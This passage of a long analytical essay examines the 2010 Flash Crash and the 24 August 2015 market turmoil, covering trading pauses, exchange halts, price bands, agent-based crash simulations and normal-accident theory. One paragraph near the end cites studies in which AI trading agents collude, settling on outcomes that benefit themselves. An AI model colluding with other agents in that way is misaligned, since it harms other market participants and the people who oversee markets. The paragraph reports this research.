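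Tyler Capital's own tests could not settle that question either. In the autumn of 2018 it hired a US law firm to run a simulated disaster, followed by a mock lawsuit. In the simulation, the firm's trading strategies together built up large positions and set off a market panic while its monitoring was not working. The staff had to loosen some of the system's controls to allow this, and the lawyers concluded that the real protections were "extremely strong". An exercise like this tests only whether one firm might start a panic, so it cannot predict what happens when many well-protected firms stop trading together.

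Abolishing the pauses would be a poor remedy. On 1 August 2012, dormant code at Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, began running and sent millions of unintended orders. Knight lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, and a competitor soon bought it. The SEC concluded that without proper internal controls, the speed of automated trading can turn a manageable error into an extreme event.

Min and Borch suggest combining firms' own precautions with stronger duties for designated market makers, which receive benefits from an exchange for supplying liquidity. Current duties are often light. The London Stock Exchange's standard agreement requires market makers in derivatives to be present for only half of a normal trading day. CME Amsterdam has the same rule and also excuses them when prices are extremely volatile.

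In the example of the five firms, if the last two had a duty to stay in the market, the fall would be limited to 5 percent when *Q* is 2,000. Those two would have to buy while everybody else was selling, and they might lose heavily. A duty strict enough to keep them in the market during a crash might also forbid a withdrawal like Tyler Capital's. Min and Borch accept that regulators would have to balance the need to keep firms trading against the need to let them withdraw.

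### Stopping everyone at once

When a single firm pauses, its buy orders disappear while others keep selling. An exchange that halts trading also stops the sellers, so new buyers can arrive before the next sale. In the earlier case, where *Q* is 2,000 and the first two firms have just left, if the exchange halts trading and one new buyer bids for 200 contracts, the depth rises from 600 to 800. The fall is then 2.5 percent, so the third firm has no reason to leave and the cascade ends.

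The five-second halt in the E-mini may have worked by giving market makers time to post buy orders before more stop-loss orders reached the market. They were taking about five seconds to start buying after a price drop. That is a long time for a program, though too short for most people to make a decision. The halt also covered all trading in the contract, because the E-mini traded only on the CME.

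US shares trade on thirteen competing national exchanges and more than 40 other venues, according to Min and Borch. The NYSE had its own safeguard that slowed trading in a share after a sharp price move, but it did not apply to other venues, so orders could go elsewhere, often to venues with fewer buyers. The slowdowns began before the CME's halt and, according to Min and Borch, did nothing to calm the market. CME Group reported that orders diverted from the NYSE overwhelmed Nasdaq's systems, though it had an interest in drawing attention to problems outside its own market.

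Gharib counts the lack of coordination between exchanges' safeguards among the main explanations for the crash. Each exchange relied on its own trading data to decide when to intervene, which was incomplete for a share that also traded elsewhere. Arbitrage programs carried price changes between venues in milliseconds, but the safeguards were not linked.

The contrast between the two markets suggests that the CME's halt caused the recovery, but does not prove it. Buyers might have returned to the E-mini at that price anyway. A contract on the whole index also attracts more potential buyers than the shares of one small company, so it may recover more easily with or without a halt.

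### Price bands and the morning of 24 August 2015

Regulators tried to apply the CME's approach to shares. On 20 May 2010, SEC chair Mary Schapiro told Congress that the stock exchanges had proposed a common pause. If a share in the S&P 500 moved by more than 10 percent in five minutes, every venue would stop trading it for five minutes to let the market attract more liquidity. A trial began in June.

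A pause of this kind comes only after trades at bad prices have happened. On 31 May 2012 the SEC approved a replacement called Limit Up-Limit Down, which the SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility* describes. It sets a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes, and no venue may trade the share outside it. If the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops everywhere for five minutes. The SEC also approved changes to the market-wide safeguard, which now stops all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent from the previous day's close. The fall on 6 May 2010 was deep enough to trigger this rule.

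The new safeguards faced a severe test on Monday, 24 August 2015. The SEC staff's research note *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) analyzes that day's trading, and Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reprints its main findings. At 9:30 a.m., the index fund SPY opened 5.2 percent below Friday's close. By 9:35 it was 7.8 percent below that close, but by 9:40 it had risen above its opening price. In the first 15 minutes, the shares of more than a fifth of S&P 500 companies fell to at least 10 percent below their Friday close.

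The price bands led to 1,278 trading halts that day. According to the SEC's count, reported in InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 1,058 of these were in 327 exchange-traded products, a category made up mostly of exchange-traded funds. Those 327 products averaged more than three halts each. The other 220 halts were in ordinary shares and other securities. Four-fifths of exchange-traded products had no halts, so the trouble was as uneven as it had been in 2010.

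The market-wide safeguard never triggered because the index it relied on was partly out of date. The S&P 500 generally uses each share's latest price from the exchange that lists it. The NYSE opens trading partly by hand, especially on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38 percent of its companies in the index. For the rest, the index still used Friday's closing prices. The published index therefore fell by only 5.2 percent, although the shares in SPY were down by 8 percent at actual trade prices. Old NYSE data had also contributed to the pauses at individual firms in 2010.

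Buyers withdrew again on August 24, 2015. In the opening minutes, order-book depth was more than 70 percent below normal for the largest companies and more than 90 percent below normal for exchange-traded products, while trading volume was several times higher than usual. Gerig and Murphy's *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* found that halts in exchange-traded funds resulted from a jump in volume and a drop in the supply of liquidity. Halts were also more likely in funds whose prices usually moved closely with the S&P 500. These findings help predict which funds halted, but they do not establish whether the halts then drove more buyers away.

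Late openings and trading halts could plausibly have led firms to bid less for exchange-traded funds or stop bidding. A firm that makes a market in a fund works out the fund's value from the shares the fund holds, and sells those shares or something similar to protect itself. If the shares have not opened, the firm has to guess the value. If it buys the fund and trading in the fund then halts, it cannot sell the fund again for at least five minutes. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* reports that Mary Jo White, who then chaired the SEC, said some exchange-traded products appeared to have traded at sharp discounts to the value of their assets. But late openings cannot be the whole explanation, because InvestmentNews reports that a fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 was also extremely volatile, even though every Nasdaq share had opened on time.

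With the price bands in place, a halted share could no longer trade on another venue, as it could in 2010. But the bands did not coordinate halts between a fund and the shares it held, so one could stop trading while the other continued. The E-mini had fallen by its 5 percent limit before the stock market opened, and it paused from 9:25 to 9:30. This pause was 60 times as long as the one in 2010, yet prices fell further when it ended. A halt evidently does not bring buyers back if they still cannot tell what the shares are worth.

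A survey of fund providers, market makers and exchange officials found broad support for changing the price-band rules but no agreement on how, according to InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24*. The executive who described the survey wanted fewer halts, so that supply and demand could work more freely. The NYSE, whose own late openings had added to the confusion, argued in *Strengthening U.S. equity* that the market's operation under such conditions needed to be strengthened further.

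## Crashes in simulated markets, with simple rules and with AI traders

In a simulated market, researchers can repeatedly rerun a day like 6 May 2010 without the fund's order, or with trading firms that keep bidding while prices fall. The traders in the simulations below neither cheat nor malfunction, so a crash among them shows that reasonable rules can be enough to cause one.

### A market made of simple traders

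An agent-based model of a market is a program that contains many smaller programs, called agents, that each represent one trader. Each agent has a few rules about when to trade, whether to buy or sell, and how much. The agents send orders to a simulated order book that works like the CME's, and their trades determine the price. The researchers choose how many agents there are, how often each one acts and how much it will hold. Matching these numbers to a real market is called calibration.

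Many models start from "zero-intelligence" traders, which place orders largely at random and neither forecast prices nor learn, so a crash among them does not require any trader to act strategically. According to *Agent-based Liquidity Risk Modelling for Financial Markets* (2025), a few probabilities can describe such a trader, which makes the model easy to fit to past data.

Paddrik and colleagues built a model of the E-mini along these lines in 2012, taking their types of trader from Kirilenko and colleagues. Paulin, Calinescu and Wooldridge (2018), in *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk*, rebuilt it with some changes. Their version has these traders:

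| Type of trader | Number | Average time between actions | Most each will hold | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small traders | 6,500 | 2 hours | no limit | Place very small orders at random around the current price |
| Fundamental buyers and sellers | 2,500 | 1 minute | no limit | Build a position gradually, but stop if the price moves more than 70 ticks in a minute |
| Opportunistic traders | 1,600 | 2 minutes | 120 | Follow a random signal that stands for news |
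| Market makers | 320 | 20 seconds | 120 | Post orders to buy and sell, but stop if the price moves more than 24 ticks in a minute |
| High-frequency traders | 16 | 0.35 seconds | 120 | Lean toward the side of the order book with more orders, and unload quickly when full |
| Distressed seller | 1 | 10 seconds | no limit | Sell at any price, in orders of up to 9 percent of the last minute's volume |

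In May 2010, 24 ticks in the E-mini were about 0.5 percent of the price, and 70 ticks were about 1.6 percent. These two stopping rules represent the pauses at real firms, and the seller's rule imitates the fund's rule.

The high-frequency traders' rule can also turn against a falling market. Each one buys with probability

*b* / (*b* + *a*),

where *b* is the quantity waiting to buy at the best price and *a* is the quantity waiting to sell. With 300 contracts on the buying side and 100 on the selling side, it buys three times out of four. If the buy orders shrink to 50 while 450 contracts are for sale, it sells nine times out of ten. It expects the price to fall because buyers are scarce, and its selling makes them scarcer.

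Paulin and colleagues ran this market in steps of 50 milliseconds for about 83 minutes of simulated time and introduced the seller after the first fifth of that time. The seller's orders use up the waiting buy orders. Once the price has dropped by more than 24 ticks in a minute, the market makers stop trading, and at 70 ticks the long-term buyers stop too. In the one run the researchers plot in full, buy orders had almost vanished about half an hour after the selling began, and the price collapsed. After the seller finished, the long-term buyers returned and the price recovered.

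The researchers then varied the size of the seller's orders and the time between them, running each of 77 combinations 100 times. They counted any fall of 5 percent within five minutes as a flash crash. Larger orders made a crash more likely, and longer gaps between orders made it less likely. For any given gap, crashes almost never happened below a certain order size. The count depends on how a flash crash is defined. Vuorenmaa and Wang, who built another model of the 2010 crash, require a fall of 10 percent and a recovery of at least half of it, which would exclude the E-mini's own drop of 5 to 6 percent.

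### How far the simulated seller resembles the fund

Paulin and colleagues took the 9 percent limit from the historical record, but they had no data on the gap between orders and chose ten seconds as a reasonable value. A seller that sends six orders a minute, each worth up to 9 percent of the previous minute's volume, can sell up to 54 percent of that volume in a minute, whereas the fund's target was 9 percent in total. The volume loop would grow without limit at 54 percent if each contract sold set off one further trade, but at 9 percent each would have to set off about ten. With these settings, the simulated market unsurprisingly crashed within about two minutes, while the real fall took more than thirteen.

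The model also gives a hint about hot-potato trading. To save computing time, Paulin and colleagues divided the number of traders by 4 in some runs and by 32 in others, and their measures of risk held up at both scales. If the division by 32 applied literally to the 16 high-frequency traders, each market had at most one, which had no other fast trader to pass its holdings to. If the crashes still happened, the withdrawal of buyers was probably a bigger cause than hot-potato trading.

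Their limits on holdings support the same conclusion. At full scale, the model's 320 market makers could hold 38,400 contracts in total, whereas the real ones never held more than 1,500. The simulated market makers therefore still have plenty of room to hold more contracts when they stop trading, unlike the real ones. The 2012 model was further off. It allowed each high-frequency trader 3,000 contracts, but Paulin and colleagues point out that the official report suggests a total of 3,000 for all of them.

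The traders in Paddrik's model placed every order within ten ticks of the best price, so the model could not produce trades at absurd prices like the one-cent stub quotes. Allowing small traders to place orders up to 1,000 ticks away made the simulated fall steeper and closer to the real one.

The opportunistic traders remain a weak point of the model. On 6 May, the real opportunistic traders, who include arbitrageurs, took most of the contracts that the intermediaries could not hold. In the model they follow a random signal, and Paulin and colleagues admit that their effect on the results is unclear.

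### How borrowing spreads a crash

The E-mini model has only one asset, so it cannot show how a crash spreads from one asset to another. Paulin and colleagues connected 50 copies of the simulated market through 50 investment funds that had all borrowed to buy assets. They define leverage as a fund's loan divided by its own capital. If prices fall, the capital shrinks while the loan stays the same, so leverage rises. When it rises too far, the lender makes a *margin call*, a demand that the fund reduce its borrowing, and the fund has to sell assets.

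Take a fund with $1 million of its own and a loan of $3 million, which holds $4 million of assets. If the assets lose a fraction *x* of their value, the fund's capital falls to 1 − 4*x* million and its leverage becomes

3 / (1 − 4*x*).

In many of the experiments, the lender acts once leverage is more than 1 percent above its starting level. This fund reaches that point when its assets lose about 0.25 percent, or $10,000. It must then sell about $30,000 of assets to bring its leverage back to 3. At any starting leverage *L*, each dollar of loss forces *L* dollars of sales. Those sales lower prices and cause losses at every other fund that holds the same assets. If the fund had spread its money evenly over 25 assets, a drop of a little over 6 percent in just one of them would force it to sell.

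The researchers set off a crash in one randomly chosen asset and then left the system alone. Usually either almost no fund went bankrupt or nearly all of them did, with a narrow boundary between the two outcomes. The example of the five firms had a similar boundary, where one extra contract emptied the order book. More leverage made collapse more likely, and so did more capital, because a richer fund has more to sell. A patient lender made collapse less likely. When leverage could rise by more than 3 percent before a margin call, crashes almost stopped spreading.

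Diversification protects a single investor, but it helped the system only when funds had borrowed modestly. At a leverage of 1.5, no chain of bankruptcies occurred when each fund held at least three-quarters of the assets. At a leverage of 3, holding more assets gave losses more ways to spread. At leverage levels in between, wide diversification made a chain of bankruptcies less likely, but a chain that did start typically bankrupted every fund.

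At high leverage, the system was often safer when the funds concentrated their biggest holdings in the same few assets, which surprised the researchers. They traced this to the assets the funds largely ignored, since a crash that began in one of those hurt few people. When they made each fund split its money equally, the advantage disappeared.

At high leverage, the crashes spread at up to 200 a minute. Paulin and colleagues say this corresponds to five minutes between the first crash and the point at which 80 percent of the affected assets had crashed, but by their own formula, 50 assets would reach that point in only about 12 seconds. In either case, a regulator would have little time to step in, and the researchers recommend taking precautions in advance.

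On 6 May, arbitrage carried the selling from futures to shares. The model leaves out arbitrage, which the researchers list as a subject for later work. Their result shows a second way that ordinary, lawful rules can spread a crash, but not that the 2010 crash spread this way.

### Crashes faster than a person can react

In all these runs, the researchers had to add a large seller to start the trouble. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues argue in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013) that trading programs can produce extreme price moves without such a trigger. Their co-author Eric Hunsader was from Nanex, which disputed the official account of the fund's role. An earlier paper from the same group, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), presents data and a theory.

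The group searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for very small, very fast crashes and upward spikes. They counted an event when a price ticked at least ten times in one direction without reversing and moved by more than 0.8 percent, all within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 events, roughly a dozen every trading day across the whole market, with about as many spikes as crashes.

The sizes of events that lasted longer than a second followed a power law, in which bigger moves become steadily rarer. Slower price changes follow the same pattern. The pattern broke down when Johnson and colleagues included shorter events. For crashes, the change began at about 650 milliseconds, roughly the time a chess grandmaster takes to notice that her king is in checkmate. The group concluded that machines alone set prices at shorter times.

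Their explanation is crowding. Each agent in their model looks at whether each of the last *m* price moves was up or down, and uses whichever of its strategies has worked best lately. The model contains 2^(*m*+1) different strategies. A program that must act within milliseconds has to be simple, so *m* is small and there are few strategies. Many firms then use the same one without knowing it, and they all trade in the same direction when recent prices favor that strategy.

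In the 2012 paper's formulas, price swings grow roughly with the square root of the number of agents, *N*, when there are many more strategies than agents, as they would if everyone acted independently. When there are fewer strategies than agents, the swings grow in proportion to *N*. The table gives the results for two cases, with swings in arbitrary units.

| Number of agents | Typical swing with 8,192 strategies | Typical swing with 16 strategies |
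|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 10 | 14 to 20 |
| 1,000 | about 30 | 144 to 204 |

This is the clearest example of a crash that no single firm causes, since no firm sends an unusual order and none can see that it is part of a crowd. The evidence is indirect, however, because the price data show when the events occurred and how large they were, but not who traded. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between explanations may require the traders' identities.

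### One order in a thin market

Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, offer a rival explanation that does not depend on a crowd. They examined the 5,140 events that met the same definition in September to November 2008 and May 2010. They attribute the events to a gap in a regulation meant to protect investors.

US rules require a trader to take the best price at every exchange before accepting a worse one, but they don't protect the orders behind those best prices. An *intermarket sweep order* lets a trader satisfy the rule by sending orders to all the best prices at once, then keep trading at one exchange. Suppose exchanges A and B each have a buyer for 100 shares at $50.00. The next buyers on A want 100 shares each at $49.80, $49.50 and $49.00, while B has a buyer for 1,000 shares at $49.99. A trader with 500 shares to sell may send 100 to B and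 400 to A. The last 100 shares sell for $49.00, although the second buyer on B would have paid 99 cents more per share.

Golub and colleagues attribute 68 percent of the events to sweep orders and about 5 percent to exchanges' own routing of ordinary orders. They could not classify the rest. In one event, in October 2008, Goldman Sachs shares fell by 1.6 percent in less than 400 milliseconds and immediately recovered. The fall consisted of 58 trades, and the last 57 carried the sweep-order mark.

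Johnson and colleagues had argued that a faulty rule about crashes could not explain their data, because spikes were as common as crashes. That argument counts against a rule that applies only to falling prices, but not against Golub's explanation, since a buyer can sweep an order book upward as easily as a seller can downward.

The two explanations differ greatly in who is to blame. No single trader leads a crowd of similar programs, but a sweep order has a sender, who sets the worst acceptable price. Golub and colleagues argue that the sender therefore knows the trade may go through far from the market price. They want regulators to act against those responsible and to consider banning such orders. They also suspect high-frequency traders of sending them, because ordinary investors cannot use them, but they call this speculation.

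Two later studies by a group of German physicists also support single orders and thin markets as the explanation for mini flash crashes. In *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes*, Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2017) studied 5,529 events in S&P 500 shares in 2007 and 2008. They reasoned that many small orders would move the best price in small steps, while one large order would move it in a single jump. They found one jump of at least half a percent in 57 percent of crashes and 60 percent of spikes. In 2008 there were 124 events in Goldman Sachs shares, whose order book had many empty price levels, and nine in Apple shares, whose book was densely filled.

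However, a jump does not identify its cause as clearly as Braun and colleagues suggest. Their data recorded times only to the nearest second, and the best price also jumps if buyers cancel their orders. In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) put more weight on such cancellations. They studied 100 heavily traded shares with timestamps of a millisecond or finer and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Almost a third of the 2021 events occurred in American Airlines shares on a single day, during a surge in their price.

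Henrichs and colleagues found that the gap between buying and selling prices typically widened before an event, and that the largest jumps came with small trading volumes. They conclude that most events happen because orders briefly run short, and that programs reacting to one another matter less. They do not rule out other mechanisms, and they call for studies with full order-book data.

Even if they are right about the final step, the order book has to thin out first. In Golub's data, the best displayed orders vanished in 38 percent of events before the public feed could report their removal. On 6 May, pauses at trading firms helped thin the book. As in the example of the five firms, finding the order that completes a crash does not show who caused it. The comparison is also limited because the E-mini fell for minutes, while Golub's events last 1.5 seconds at most.

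### Traders that learn their own rules

Every agent so far follows rules or picks from strategies that a researcher wrote. In *Ex Machina*, a working paper published by the European Central Bank (ECB) in May 2026, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues instead use AI agents in place of human investors in a mutual fund. Each agent decides whether to leave its money in the fund or withdraw it.

Such a fund is fragile because investors who leave can impose costs on those who stay. In an invented example, ten investors own equal shares in a fund with $1,000 of assets, which will be worth 10 percent more if the fund holds on to them. Anyone who leaves now gets $100, as long as the money lasts, but a hurried sale raises only 70 cents per dollar of assets. If everyone stays, each investor ends up with $110. If five leave, they get $100 each and those who stay get about $63. If all ten leave, the fund raises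 $700 and everyone gets $70. Even then, each investor is better off leaving, because anyone who stayed alone would get nothing.

One of the two kinds of AI was Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. It estimates how much each action earns in each situation, updates the estimates after every round and increasingly chooses the action with the highest estimate. Anand and colleagues found that Q-learning investors coordinated well but withdrew too much when the fund might fail, which made it more fragile. Their shorter account, *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), likens the result to a bank run.

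The invented example shows how learning programs could fall into such a trap. While they are experimenting, about half of them leave in a typical round. Those who leave earn $100 and those who stay earn about $63, so each program learns to leave, even though no programmer wrote a rule telling it to. Soon they all leave and earn $70, and any program that tries staying gets nothing, which reinforces leaving.

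The other investors were large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which reason from a written description of the situation. They were less prone to runs and seemed to grasp the logic of the game, but their beliefs differed, which made their behavior more varied and harder to predict. Variety might still have some benefit, since adding agents with randomly chosen strategies to Johnson's crowding model shrinks the extreme moves by a factor of up to about 1.4.

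Learning programs can also coordinate to their own advantage. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* contrasts the runs, which were "lose-lose" for the Q-learning investors, with studies of algorithmic collusion, including 2025 work by Dou and colleagues, in which AI agents settle on an outcome that benefits all of them. Coordinated trading is weak evidence of a scheme if programs can reach it by themselves, and even weaker if they all lose by it.

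The ECB experiment resembles 6 May less than the other models do. Its investors choose between staying and leaving, with no order book or arbitrage, and the researchers chose a game in which runs were already possible. It does show that the danger remains without hand-written rules, and that the outcome depends on the kind of AI. An investigator of a crash among such investors could not find the cause by looking for a bad rule in their code, since each program's behavior comes from what it learned alongside the others.

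### From a possible crash to the real one

These models show that interaction can be enough to produce a crash, but not that it produced the one on 6 May. Paulin and colleagues note that several models with different rules reproduce the same sharp fall and quick recovery, so resemblance to that day's price curve is not enough to choose between them. They also checked that their simulated prices shared other features of real ones, such as frequent extreme moves and long spells of high volatility. But a model can pass these tests even if its traders withdraw for different reasons than the real firms did.

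A large order that a program splits into many pieces is particularly hard to simulate with confidence. *Agent-based Liquidity Risk Modelling for Financial Markets* notes that two earlier modeling frameworks report the price impact of a single market order, but not of an order spread over a period, as the fund's was. It is also unclear how to set the parameter that controls this impact in one of the frameworks.

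A closer test of the 2010 crash would start from the fund's actual orders, including how far apart they were and how many waited for a buyer. It would give the market makers their real capacity and make the arbitrageurs respond to share prices. If the simulated market crashed at about the right time and depth, researchers could run it again without the fund, or with firms that did not pause, and see whether it still crashed.

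## Whether the crash fits the theory of normal accidents

Min and Borch make the fullest case that the Flash Crash was a normal accident in Charles Perrow's sense, meaning that it resulted from unforeseen interactions in a complex and tightly coupled system. This claim goes further than the simulations can support, because Perrow's theory would also explain why a market organized this way will eventually crash and why more safety devices may not prevent it.

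The official report tends to support the same view, though it doesn't use Perrow's terms. Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010) reprints the report's lessons, including a warning that interaction between selling programs and trading strategies "can quickly erode liquidity".

### Perrow's criteria applied to 6 May

Safety devices provide the best support for the theory. Perrow argued that backups and automatic protections often make accidents more likely, because they add parts that can interact unexpectedly and they make people overconfident. On 6 May the trading firms' pauses worked as intended, but each one left fewer buy orders for everybody else. The NYSE's slowdowns let orders flow to venues with fewer buyers. Even the exchanges' power to cancel bad trades did harm, because some firms stopped buying for fear that an exchange would cancel only one of two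 offsetting trades. The CME's five-second halt is the exception, since it apparently helped.

The crash also clearly involved hidden interactions. Traders could see how many contracts were waiting near the current price, but not the size of the fund's order, the stop-loss orders below the market or the limits at which other firms would stop trading. The sell algorithm used trading volume as a sign of willing buyers, much as the operators at Three Mile Island used the water level in a connected tank to judge how much water was in the reactor.

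It is less clear that the sequence was unplanned. Perrow contrasts complex interactions with linear ones, which follow an order that people expect and understand. Parts of the crash were familiar. Traders already knew that stop-loss orders can trigger one another, and the CME had built its safeguard for that reason. Nobody seems to have foreseen how a volume rule, rapid reselling, late data and data checks would combine, but almost any accident looks unforeseen when described in enough detail.

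Min and Borch point out that trading programs monitor the order book and react to each other's orders, the fastest within millionths of a second. A program that detects buy orders piling up may buy before the price rises, and its own order then changes the order book for the others. The coupling was very tight in the 14 seconds before the halt, when no person could have stepped in. It was much looser at the beginning, since the fund's program had already been selling for over 13 minutes before those last seconds, long enough for somebody at the fund to stop it.

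The market had little slack in one respect, because the intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts and the fund wanted to sell 75,000. But it had slack in another, because trades can be reversed, unlike a reactor meltdown, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 of them. However, according to Cliff and Northrop (2012), in *The Global Financial Markets*, many people thought the choice of trades to cancel was arbitrary. No rule allowed anyone to cancel currency trades, although exchange rates had also swung wildly that afternoon.

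### Supporters who give different reasons

Three Mile Island had an owner, designers and a control room, but nobody designed or ran the market as a whole. *Large-scale Complex IT Systems* (Sommerville, Cliff and colleagues, 2011) therefore calls it a "coalition of systems". Its members follow common protocols and cooperate, sometimes reluctantly, because it suits each of them. They may be rivals, and they can change their programs or leave without consulting anyone. The paper blames the crash on interactions among such systems, not on software bugs.

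They distinguish two kinds of complexity. A system has *epistemic* complexity if its parts are connected in fixed ways but there are too many connections for anyone to understand in practice. Better tools and more study can reduce this. A system has *inherent* complexity if the connections change as people use it, so that studying the parts cannot reveal how the whole will behave. They consider coalitions inherently complex. If they are right, an investigator who had read every firm's code on 5 May could not have predicted the next day's crash.

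This account makes one of Perrow's conditions almost too easy to meet, because if nobody designed the system, no designer could have foreseen the accident. Sommerville and colleagues also claim that there were no advance indicators that the market was becoming unstable. That seems too strong, because in the final minutes, at least, anyone could see the buy orders near the current price disappearing, although nobody had decided in advance how few would be dangerous.

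Chris Clearfield, a risk consultant, and James Owen Weatherall, who wrote *The Physics of Wall Street*, combine Perrow's theory with an idea from physics in an April 2015 article for *Nautilus*. In *self-organized criticality*, a system drifts by itself into a state where a small disturbance can have an enormous effect. Their example is a pile of sand that grows one grain at a time. Most grains stay where they land, but occasionally one dislodges its neighbors and starts an avalanche. That grain is no different from the rest, so the state of the pile explains the avalanche. Clearfield and Weatherall conclude that it is a mistake to ask whether the fund or Navinder Sarao, who was arrested that week, "really" caused the crash.

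Some argue that if a single large order or one manipulator could move the market by 5 percent, such crashes would happen much more often. This shows that such an order is not enough by itself, but it may still have been necessary for the crash. A very large order in a very fragile market may be as rare as the crash was. The fund's order was also not an ordinary trade, since the fund had sold a similar amount before at a much slower pace.

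Sandpile models predict that avalanche sizes follow a power law. Johnson and colleagues found this pattern only in the slower of the sudden price moves they studied. This is weak support for the sandpile model, because many other processes also produce power laws.

Cliff and Northrop call the crash a "normal failure" and add a history of ignored warnings. They borrow the idea of *normalization of deviance* from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. When people do not know exactly where a system's safe limits lie, and an event outside the expected limits causes no disaster, they may conclude that the limits are wider than they had thought. Insulating material had struck the shuttle on 64 missions before such a strike destroyed Columbia in 2003. The shuttle's design did not allow for any strikes, but NASA had come to treat the damage as routine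 maintenance.

The London Stock Exchange adopted automatic pauses soon after the 1987 crash. An influential 2008 report by the Institute of International Finance, an association of financial firms, proposed similar measures, but Cliff and Northrop believe US markets resisted them until May 2010. Nine days before the Flash Crash, Cliff had sent the British government the final version of a paper on the danger, and an American academic had repeatedly warned the SEC.

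Cliff and Northrop's addition is hard to reconcile with Perrow's theory. If people saw the danger and resisted a remedy, the crash resulted from a poor decision as well as from the structure of the market. The evidence of resistance is thin, however. Cliff and Northrop present it only as a plausible reading, and the CME already had a working safeguard for the E-mini.

### Good management and good control

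Min and Borch draw on high-reliability theory, the main rival to Perrow's theory, which is based on research on aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Its supporters hold that a well-run organization can prevent accidents even with dangerous technology, and they attribute accidents to poor management. Min and Borch list five habits that Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe found in such organizations: looking for small failures, distrusting simple explanations, paying close attention to operations, preparing to recover from trouble, and letting the people with the most expertise decide.

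These habits could have had opposite effects at the fund and at the trading firms on 6 May. A reviewer at the fund who looked for small failures might have noticed that the sell algorithm had no price limit. More vigilance at the trading firms would probably have led them to pause trading more often.

The theory also draws on organizations unlike trading firms. Most are public bodies with little competition, so no shareholder presses them to sacrifice safety for profit. Their safety also depends on people who watch the work as it happens. Min and Borch quote Paul Scharre, who studies autonomous weapons, as saying that with fully autonomous systems "the machine is on its own", at least for a time. Even the careful staff of Tyler Capital took almost half an hour to stop trading after the cables failed.

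Nancy Leveson, a systems engineer, offers a more technical alternative. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) notes that she studies the same features of accidents as Perrow but has more confidence in engineering and organizational improvements. Her method, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. A controller sends commands to a process, receives feedback and uses it to update its model of the process. An accident occurs when control fails to keep the system within safe limits, which can happen even if every component works.

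In *High Frequency Trading, Accident Investigation, and the 6 May 2010 Stock Market* (2014), Vecellio applied STAMP to the E-mini for MITRE, an American non-profit research organization. In his model, the controlled process is the exchange's execution engine, which carries out trades, and its two controllers are the order book and the circuit breaker. The order book sends the engine the trades to carry out and receives data on completed trades. The circuit breaker monitors the order book and halts trading if the next trade would move the price too far.

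In STAMP, control can be inadequate in four ways. Vecellio illustrates only the last with the E-mini, but the events of 6 May suggest examples of the others.

| Failure of control | Possible example from 6 May |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives a necessary command | No authority halted a collapsing share on every venue at once |
| A controller gives an unsafe command | The sell algorithm sent more orders as buyers disappeared |
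| A command comes too early or too late | The E-mini halt came when under 1 percent of the morning's buy orders remained |
| An action stops too soon or lasts too long | The halt could have ended before buyers returned |

The CME's policy fixed the halt at five seconds. Vecellio's main finding is that the timing of the restart did not depend on feedback about the market's stability, so nothing prevented the halt from ending too soon. He also notes that no feedback control existed to stop traders from destabilizing the market with unbalanced buy and sell orders.

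The halt's fixed length did no visible harm on 6 May, because prices recovered afterwards. His warning fits 24 August 2015 better, when the E-mini paused for five minutes and fell further after trading resumed. An exchange could instead wait to resume trading until buy and sell orders were roughly in balance, but a market without willing buyers might then stay closed for hours, leaving people who needed to sell unable to do so.

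Defining the safe limits is harder. Engineers know the temperature at which nuclear fuel melts. Vecellio says control was lost when prices no longer reflected the underlying value of companies, but no exchange knows that value. Markets normally rely on price as feedback, since a lower price attracts buyers and discourages sellers. The sell algorithm relied on volume instead. STAMP is useful here because analysts can use it to identify a wrong model inside one controller, which adding a price limit could correct. Perrow's theory does not lead to such a specific remedy.

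### Layers of defense

Safety engineers also use the Swiss cheese model, in which each defense is a slice with holes. An accident happens when the holes line up. *From latent risk to market collapse* (Haynes, 2026) applies the model to flash crashes, with five layers of defense: circuit breakers, controls on algorithms, monitoring of liquidity, regulatory oversight and human intervention.

If each layer fails independently on one day in ten, all five fail together on one day in 100,000. But suppose that on one day in 1,000, the market is under so much stress that each layer has an 80 percent chance of failing. All five then fail on about a third of those days, or roughly one day in 3,000 overall. Each layer would still fail on about one day in ten, so testing them separately would not reveal the danger. On 6 May, the speed of the fall put several defenses under stress at once.

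Picturing defenses as layers with holes leaves out something Perrow emphasized, which is that a defense can work and still make matters worse for others, as the trading firms' pauses did. A hole is only a place where a defense does nothing. The two theories therefore lead to different remedies. Haynes wants more layers and more variety among them, while Perrow would expect each new layer to add interactions. Variety can also do harm, as when the five trading firms' differing limits made the order book easier to empty.

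### Wrongdoing and the crisis of 2008

Scholars had already debated whether Perrow's theory covered the 2008 financial crisis. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Innovating Our Way to a Meltdown* recommended seeing the crisis as a systems accident, because risky US mortgages were too small a part of world credit to bring down banks on two continents by themselves. Palmer and Maher (2010), in *A normal accident analysis of the mortgage meltdown*, similarly treated unusually high mortgage defaults as a component failure that became a disaster because the financial sector was complex and tightly coupled. They also allowed for wrongdoing in the design of that sector and in the meltdown.

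In *The meltdown was not an accident*, Perrow (2010) rejected this use of his theory. He accepted that the system was complex and tightly coupled but blamed people who knew what risks they were imposing on their firms, their clients and society. In his view, complexity and coupling "only made deception easier and the consequences more extensive".

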